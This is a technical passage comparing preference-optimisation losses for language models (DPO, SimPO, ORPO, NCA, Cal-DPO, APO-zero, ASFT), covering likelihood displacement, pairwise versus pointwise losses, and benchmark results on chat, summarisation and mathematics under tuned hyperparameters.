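Pointwise losses give each response its own target, so they need a score with a meaningful zero, such as the reference log-ratio. It is zero for every response at the start of training, then positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.

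Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive noise contrastive alignment (NCA) from a guessing game. Given one response, a classifier has to decide whether it came from the optimal policy or the reference model. A log-ratio of zero means that both are equally plausible sources. For a preference pair, with r = βs, the loss is

−log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

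The second term limits how far training raises the chosen response's probability. The upward and downward gradients on that probability cancel at r_w = log 2. If β = 1, the response is then twice as likely as under the reference model. If β = 0.1, it is 1,024 times as likely.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, instead add two squared errors to a DPO loss without β:

−log σ(s_w − s_l) + (s_w − 1/(2β))² + (s_l + 1/(2β))²

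At β = 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5. A log-ratio of +5 means a response has become 148 times as likely. Good responses can't all become that much more likely if they already make up more than 1 in 148 of the model's outputs, so the +5 target is better read as a steady upward push than as a value that training should reach.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* proposes APO-zero, whose loss is −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l). Minimising this loss pushes r_w up and r_l down. The push on each is strongest when its value is near zero and weakens as the value moves away in either direction.

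These are the weights on the first worked pair at β = 0.1:

| Loss | Both responses, before training | Chosen, after | Rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| APO-zero | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| NCA | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.5 | 12.0 | −2.0 |

All four losses start with equal weights, so with the gradients from the earlier example, the first step would lower the chosen response's likelihood under all of them. A pointwise loss corrects displacement once it has begun. NCA's ratio rises to 1.62, which is inside the band. Cal-DPO's negative weight now pushes the rejected response, which has passed its target of −5, back up. APO-zero's ratio reaches only 1.09, still too low to stop the chosen response from falling, so specifying a direction in the loss doesn't guarantee that the likelihood will move that way. APO-zero's push would almost vanish if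 r_w fell to −5.

In practice the correction often works. When Xiao and colleagues trained an SFT version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' log-ratio fell below zero with DPO but stayed positive with Cal-DPO. Chen, He and colleagues found the same contrast between DPO and NCA. In vision-language training, *ACPO* (2026) reports that the chosen reward rose briefly and then declined with DPO, while an asymmetric constraint kept it fairly steady, with most of the change occurring in the rejected reward.

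Other scores are zero at less useful points. The log-odds are zero at p = 0.5, a level of confidence that is unrelated to preference and that good chat responses rarely reach. ASFT's alignment term is the pointwise loss on log-odds, so on the first pair before training its d_w is about 3.4 times its d_l.

Because the average log-likelihood is never positive, a pointwise loss of the form −log σ(βs_w) − log σ(−βs_l) would score every chosen response as a failure and every rejected one as already mostly suppressed. With β = 2, d_w would be about 15 times d_l on the first pair, so the loss would do little more than SFT. Subtracting a baseline, such as the reference model's average, would give the score a meaningful zero but bring back the reference model. SimPO avoids this problem because it uses the gap between the two scores, where any baseline common to both responses cancels.

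### When displacement does harm

Some displacement is unavoidable when the SFT model is the reference and also writes the responses. The expected log-ratio of those responses is then −KL(πref ‖ πθ), which is negative unless the two models are identical. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-likelihood of such responses, though the better ones can still become more likely.

A chosen response can lose probability at the exact RLHF optimum. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the middle response beats the worst one in 73 per cent of comparisons. But at β = 0.5, its optimal probability falls from 0.30 to 0.16 because the best response gains so much. A loss that always raises the probability of chosen responses would work against that optimum.

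A fall in the chosen response's likelihood doesn't matter much in itself, since the policy would almost never have written that exact wording anyway. The accompanying changes in other responses' likelihoods matter more. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain likelihood are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They take DPO's success at general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

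Displacement is less likely to be benign in mathematics and code. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that few responses to such problems are correct, so probability that leaves a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO lowered Mixtral 8×7B's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. The explanation is plausible, but the two losses also weight pairs differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of displacement.

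Making the chosen responses likelier could make a model worse if its own answers are better, for example if they would score 9 out of 10 and the chosen responses score 8. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* estimates that weaker models than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80 per cent of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. For models whose answers are better than the chosen ones, it offers APO-down, which lowers the chosen response's likelihood while still widening the gap to the rejected one.

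## Comparisons under equal tuning

Researchers who propose a new preference score nearly always report that it beats DPO's, but their results conflict. In 2024, Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with a range of methods and reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 44.7 per cent for SimPO, 40.3 for DPO and 28.5 for ORPO. Hong and colleagues had found ORPO better than DPO earlier the same year. The order was the same with three other starting models:

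| Starting model | Before | DPO | IPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO's advantage over DPO varied with the benchmark and the starting model. On Arena-Hard, it led by 7.5 points with the Llama base model but by only 1.2 with the instruct model, and all the methods scored nearly the same on MT-Bench. Meng and colleagues tuned every baseline and started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods, because ORPO did worse from a base model. However, they kept the SFT term in ORPO's loss, and later experiments suggest that this term hurt its performance.

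Changing a single hyperparameter can reverse the ranking of two methods. On the public AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, ORPO's Mistral 7B model scores 14.7 and Zephyr, which was trained using DPO with β = 0.1, scores 13.4. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* reports 16.25 for DPO with β = 0.01, which is higher than ORPO's score. The ORPO score was taken from the leaderboard, so only DPO was tuned further. The reversal shows that Zephyr was a weak baseline, but not which method is better when both are well tuned. Both leads are also below two points, and each score has a sampling error of about one point.

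### Adding one component at a time

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, broke down more than ten DPO variants into seven components and tested what each contributes. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt and used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst. They then trained the Llama model on these pairs for three epochs. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B Instruct judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The last column averages the change in the length-controlled and raw win rates over both judges.

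| Added to DPO | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | GPT-4 judge, raw | Llama judge, length-controlled | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9 | 42.3 | 57.8 | – |
| Averaging over tokens | 44.3 | 42.4 | 61.4 | +1.8 |
| Contextual scaling | 41.1 | 41.4 | 60.1 | +0.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 42.9 | 42.5 | 58.9 | +0.1 |
| Mixed reference | 40.2 | 41.3 | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| Target margin | 41.7 | 39.9 | 59.0 | −0.7 |
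| IPO's squared loss | 39.5 | 39.1 | 58.1 | −1.2 |

Contextual scaling multiplies the score gap by a factor that is larger when the reference model is more certain about the next tokens. Rejection sampling changes the training pairs so that they look more like responses from the optimal policy.

Averaging was the only change that clearly helped when added to DPO by itself. This tests averaging more cleanly than comparing DPO with SimPO, because the reference model, loss and data stay the same, and Zhao and colleagues retuned β for the averaged version. With GPT-4 as the judge, averaging raised the length-corrected win rate by 2.4 points, while the raw win rate stayed the same and responses became about 10 per cent shorter.

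The target margin, which improves SimPO, made DPO steadily worse as it increased. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SimPO's margin really does the work of a reference model. A fixed margin has the same effect as a reference model that favours the chosen response by the same amount per token on every pair. They mix this imaginary reference with the real one:

loss = −log σ(β × Aθ − αβ × Aref − (1 − α)γ)

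Aθ and Aref are the gaps in average log-likelihood under the policy and the reference model. Setting α = 1 gives length-normalised DPO, and α = 0 gives SimPO. On the first worked pair after training, Aθ is −0.10 and Aref is −0.20. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is 0.60 at α = 1, 1.46 at α = 0 and 0.97 at α = 0.5.

Mixing had no consistent effect on ordinary DPO, but it raised the score of length-normalised DPO from 44.3 to 47.5. Rejection sampling slightly improved ordinary DPO and slightly harmed length-normalised DPO. Adding an SFT term lowered the score of length-normalised DPO from 44.3 to 39.9.

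RainbowPO combines averaging, mixing and contextual scaling with an adjusted learning-rate warm-up, and scores 51.7. The score drops to 45.7 without averaging, 48.5 without contextual scaling and 50.5 without mixing. The evidence for mixing is weak, because the version without it scored higher when Llama 3 70B was the judge. Zhao and colleagues used a single model, added components in sequence and tuned mainly the setting specific to each new component, so they could have missed better combinations.

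A comparison of SimPO with DPO shows how much the length of training matters. After one epoch, SimPO led by 48.0 to 38.0. After three epochs and further tuning of both, its lead had shrunk from 10 points to 4.7, at 48.4 to 43.7, almost entirely because DPO had improved. The remaining lead also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, SimPO was ahead by only 0.8 points on the length-controlled rate and behind by 1.7 on the raw rate.

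ORPO scored 22.91 after one epoch, practically the same as Llama 3 8B Instruct before the run (22.92). Either the run hardly changed the model or the changes had no net effect, so we can learn very little from this result about log-odds as a preference score.

### A common grid for eight methods

Gorbatovski and colleagues made a broader comparison, which took 651 GPU-days. They trained models with four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). ORPO and ASFT use log-odds, SimPO uses the average log-likelihood, and the other five use the reference log-ratio.

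The chat experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, trained first on 207,865 UltraChat conversations and then for one epoch on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. Another experiment trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts, using 73,396 preference pairs. Every method started from the same SFT model and was tried with at least six values of β, usually with four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives the main ranges for the Llama models and the best settings on the 8B model.

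| Method | β tried | Best β | Best learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.003 | 10 |
| IPO | 0.0007 to 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| SimPO | 0.05 to 5 | 1.0 | 6 |
| ORPO | 0.05 to 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| APO-Zero | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.003 | 3 |
| NCA | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 0.0003 | 3 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00005 to 0.003 | 0.0003 | 3 |
| ASFT | 0.05 to 2 | 0.1 | 7 |

DPO's best β is about a thirtieth of the usual 0.1. This is close to SimPO's best β divided by response length, which is 0.0033 per token for a 305-token response.

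The tuning was not completely equal. SimPO had only one learning rate on the 8B model, with its margin fixed at half of β. DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate in the grid and three of the pointwise methods at the lowest, so some methods might improve outside that range. Gorbatovski and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same AlpacaEval 2 scores that they report, which favours methods whose results vary a lot between settings. To check for this, they averaged each method's three best runs on the 8B model. The pairwise methods still scored higher, at 25.7 to 27.1 against 20.3 to 22.8 for the pointwise ones. ORPO's score dropped the most, from 28.3 for its best run to 25.7 for the average.

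### ORPO and ASFT after separate fine-tuning

Before comparing ORPO and ASFT with the others, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether their one-stage design and lack of β were a handicap. They used Llama 3.1 8B and took both the SFT examples and the preference pairs from UltraFeedback. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, with the SFT term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
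| SFT first, then the loss with its SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT first, then the loss without its SFT term | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 starting from the same SFT model, so ORPO went from far behind DPO to level with it. DPO was still about two points ahead on both the raw win rate and Arena-Hard.

The middle row shows that adding an SFT stage did not help by itself. The gain came from removing the SFT term from preference training. This probably explains much of ORPO's poor results in the experiments by Meng and colleagues, who started from an SFT model but kept the term. It is also consistent with the drop that Zhao and colleagues saw when they added an SFT term to length-normalised DPO.

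Gorbatovski and colleagues next multiplied the log-odds by β. They compared the best β for each method with β = 1, which gives the original loss without its SFT term. On the 8B chat model, tuning β added 3.5 points to ORPO's length-controlled win rate and 8.3 to ASFT's. On Reddit summaries, it added 7.0 points to ORPO's win rate and 43.4 to ASFT's.

ASFT gains more because β changes the balance between its two terms. On the first worked pair before training, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the ratio of ASFT's upward push to its downward push from 3.4 to 1.9, close to ORPO's 1.8. The original results for both methods therefore understate how well log-odds can work as a score.

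### Results on chat and summarisation

With these changes, Gorbatovski and colleagues obtained the following win rates. GPT-4o compared the summaries with reference summaries for 500 posts. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

| Method | Reddit summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
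| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

On the 8B model, the four pairwise methods are within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. Each pairwise method beats every pointwise method by at least 3.6 points. On the 3B model, the two groups are not divided in this way on AlpacaEval 2. On Reddit summaries, all the methods except ASFT win more than 90 per cent of comparisons, which leaves little room for differences.

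Mistral 7B gives the most direct comparison with the earlier results, because Meng and colleagues also started from its base version and used UltraChat and UltraFeedback. They reported 11.8 for IPO and 21.5 for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues obtained 24.5 for IPO and 23.1 for SimPO, although their SFT model was slightly worse (6.9 against 8.4). SimPO went from leading by almost ten points to trailing slightly. Differences in the SFT models may have contributed, but tuning is the most likely reason for such a large change.

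The pairwise methods again beat the pointwise ones on Mistral, on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But the two groups differed by at most 0.6 points in length-controlled win rate, since Cal-DPO reached 22.5.

### Results on mathematics

A program can check answers to mathematics problems, so these tests avoid the biases of a GPT-4 judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on step-by-step solutions from the UltraInteract dataset, using 78,080 examples for SFT and 52,864 preference pairs. They averaged the success rate over six tests, ranging from GSM8K's school problems to AIME's competition problems, with four random seeds.

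They also tested AlphaPO's score and f-DPO's forward KL score, each with both a pairwise and a pointwise loss.

| Score | Method or loss | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | SFT only | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Reference log-ratio | DPO, pairwise | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Reference log-ratio | IPO, pairwise | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| Reference log-ratio | APO-Zero, pointwise | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| Reference log-ratio | NCA, pointwise | 28.6 | 30.8 |
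| Reference log-ratio | Cal-DPO, pointwise | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| Average log-likelihood | SimPO, pairwise | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Log-odds | ORPO, pairwise | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| Log-odds | ASFT, pointwise | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | Pairwise | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| AlphaPO | Pointwise | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | Pairwise | 26.7 | 28.4 |
| Forward KL | Pointwise | 26.4 | 27.5 |

At 7B, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise methods overlap, with the pointwise Cal-DPO and ASFT both above the pairwise SimPO. At 14B, all four original pairwise methods score higher than all four pointwise ones, though SimPO leads Cal-DPO by only half a point. The difference comes mostly from the harder problems. On MATH500, which is harder than GSM8K, the pairwise methods solved between 54.2 and 55.0 per cent and the pointwise ones between 50.3 and 51.2. On GSM8K, Cal-DPO had the highest score of any 14B model, at 87.6 per cent.

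DPO and ORPO perform equally well at 14B despite their different scores. AlphaPO with a pairwise loss differs from SimPO by 0.5 points at 7B and 0.1 at 14B, so changing the shape of SimPO's score had little effect here, even though the search covered several values of α. From these results and the chat experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that quality depends largely on whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise, and that the choice of score is secondary.

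### An explanation through prompt bias

The proposed explanation concerns the average score of the responses to a prompt, which Gorbatovski and colleagues call prompt-specific bias. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap, so it gives the model no reason to shift this average. A pointwise loss does. For ASFT with β = 1, the slope of the loss when both scores shift together is

σ(s_w) + σ(s_l) − 1

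For the first worked pair before training, this is 0.30 + 0.37 − 1 = −0.33, so raising both scores by the same small amount lowers the loss.

They argue that correcting these averages takes up capacity that the model could otherwise use to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly. The pointwise losses would therefore do worse only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, since the model has enough capacity for both corrections on an easy task and too little for either on a very hard one.

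To test this, they trained very small neural networks to score artificial responses. Each prompt and each response was a single number, and each network had one hidden layer of one to eight units. In one version of the data, they added 0.9 to both responses for half of the prompts, which created a bias without changing which response was better. They repeated each setting 1,000 times.

All the losses gave the same accuracy without the added bias. With the bias added, the pointwise losses removed more of it but ranked the responses less accurately when the network had three hidden units. The differences were within the error bars with one unit and disappeared with more than four.

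The measure of bias was the intraclass correlation, 2 × (variance of the prompt averages)/(variance of all scores) − 1. It is −1 if every prompt has the same average score and approaches 1 if nearly all the variation is between prompts. For example, scores of 3 and 1 on one prompt and −1 and −3 on another give a correlation of 0.6. Among the trained 8B chat models, the pairwise ones had higher correlations, as the explanation predicts. The results for the 3B models were mixed.

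The capacity argument is hard to refute with the present data because nobody measured task difficulty separately. Summarisation with a 3B model counts as easy and chat with the same model as hard, mainly because neither shows a clear gap. If the argument is right, the gap in mathematics should shrink again for models well above 14B, which can be tested.

The small networks also all used β = 1, whereas the best values for the pointwise losses on the 8B model were 0.1 or less. With a small β, a pointwise loss is almost linear in each score, so it depends almost entirely on the gap between the two scores. On the first worked pair, the incentive to shift both scores together is 47 per cent of the push on the chosen response's score when ASFT's β is 1, but 7 per cent when β is 0.1. A weak incentive could still add up over thousands of steps, but it makes prompt bias a less convincing explanation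 for a difference of five points.

The same small β suggests another explanation. A nearly linear loss gives every pair almost the same weight, however well the model already ranks it. A pairwise loss reduces the weight as the gap grows, which leaves more of the training signal for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. The experiments do not separate this effect from prompt bias.

### How secondary is the score?

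The forward KL results are the clearest evidence that the choice of score matters. With a pairwise loss, forward KL reached 26.7 at 7B and 28.4 at 14B, below every other trained method, pairwise or pointwise, except its own pointwise version. Replacing DPO's log-ratio with forward KL while keeping the pairwise loss lowered results by 3.4 points at 7B and 4.4 at 14B. Switching from a pairwise to a pointwise loss while keeping the same score lowered them by 0.2 to 1.8 points at 7B and 0.9 to 2.4 at 14B.

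Forward KL was tuned less, with two learning rates at 7B and one at 14B. But Wang and colleagues had also found it less accurate than DPO, and its extremely steep slope for unlikely responses is a reason to expect lower accuracy. A poor score can therefore outweigh the advantage of a pairwise loss. The finding that scores are interchangeable applies to the reference log-ratio, the average log-likelihood and the log-odds, whose slopes are much gentler.

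Even for these scores, the design makes it hard to isolate an effect. Only ORPO and ASFT use log-odds, and both average over tokens, whereas none of the methods with a reference log-ratio does. ORPO and DPO therefore differ in averaging, in the reference model and in the conversion to odds, and a benefit from one difference could cancel a loss from another. The comparison doesn't include an averaged log-ratio, which Zhao and colleagues found to be 2.4 points better than DPO's score. Comparing SimPO with ORPO comes closer to isolating the effect of the odds, because both average over tokens and neither uses a reference model. ORPO was ahead by 0.6 points on the 8B chat model and by 0.7 and 1.3 points in mathematics, but SimPO also differs in having a target margin.

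The score also seems to matter more with a pointwise loss. On the 8B chat model, log-odds scored highest among the pairwise methods but lowest among the pointwise ones, 2.3 points below the next lowest. A likely reason is that a pointwise loss needs a score with a meaningful zero, which the reference log-ratio has and log-odds lacks. Averaging over both types of loss hides these opposite results.

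The statistical test for the type of loss needs careful interpretation too. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the difference between the pairwise and pointwise averages with the differences for all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. On the 8B model, the real division gave the largest difference on all four chat measures, so the p-value was 1/70, or 0.014. This is the smallest value the test can produce, whatever the size of the difference. On the 3B model, the p-value was also 0.014 for the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, but 0.057 for the length-controlled rate and 0.44 for MT-Bench.

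The four measures come from the same trained models, so they do not confirm the result independently. The methods are not independent either, since several differ only in the formula they apply to the same log-ratio. An equivalent test for log-odds would compare two methods with six. There are only 28 ways to split eight methods like this, so the p-value could not fall below 0.036. The experiment could detect a difference between types of loss much more easily than one between scores.

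Across the chat experiments, methods with a reference model were also generally more stable when the learning rate was high relative to β, although their best results were no better. Gorbatovski and colleagues then varied the amount of SFT data, training Llama 3.1 8B on between 1 and 100 per cent of UltraChat before applying each preference method with its best settings from the main experiment. With about 10 per cent of the conversations, all the methods reached at least 95 per cent of their full-data performance. With only 1 to 5 per cent, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did best. At 3 per cent, ASFT overtook SimPO and ORPO, so the division between pairwise and pointwise losses no longer held with little SFT data.

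The reference model may help DPO here by limiting how far the policy moves before the policy has properly learned to answer instructions, even though a reference model with little SFT is weak and might be expected to hold DPO back. But the settings came from models with full SFT, so SimPO and ORPO might recover with a different β.

Gorbatovski and colleagues restrict their conclusion to fixed sets of preference pairs, and their largest model has 14 billion parameters. A pointwise loss might behave differently when the policy keeps generating new responses during training, which changes the pairs. The *RainbowPO* experiments test an intermediate case, in which the model generated its own training pairs before training began. After both methods were tuned, SimPO led DPO by 4.8 points in those experiments, compared with 0.8 on the 8B model trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs. The two studies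 also differ in starting model and number of epochs, so the source of the pairs is only one possible reason for the larger lead.
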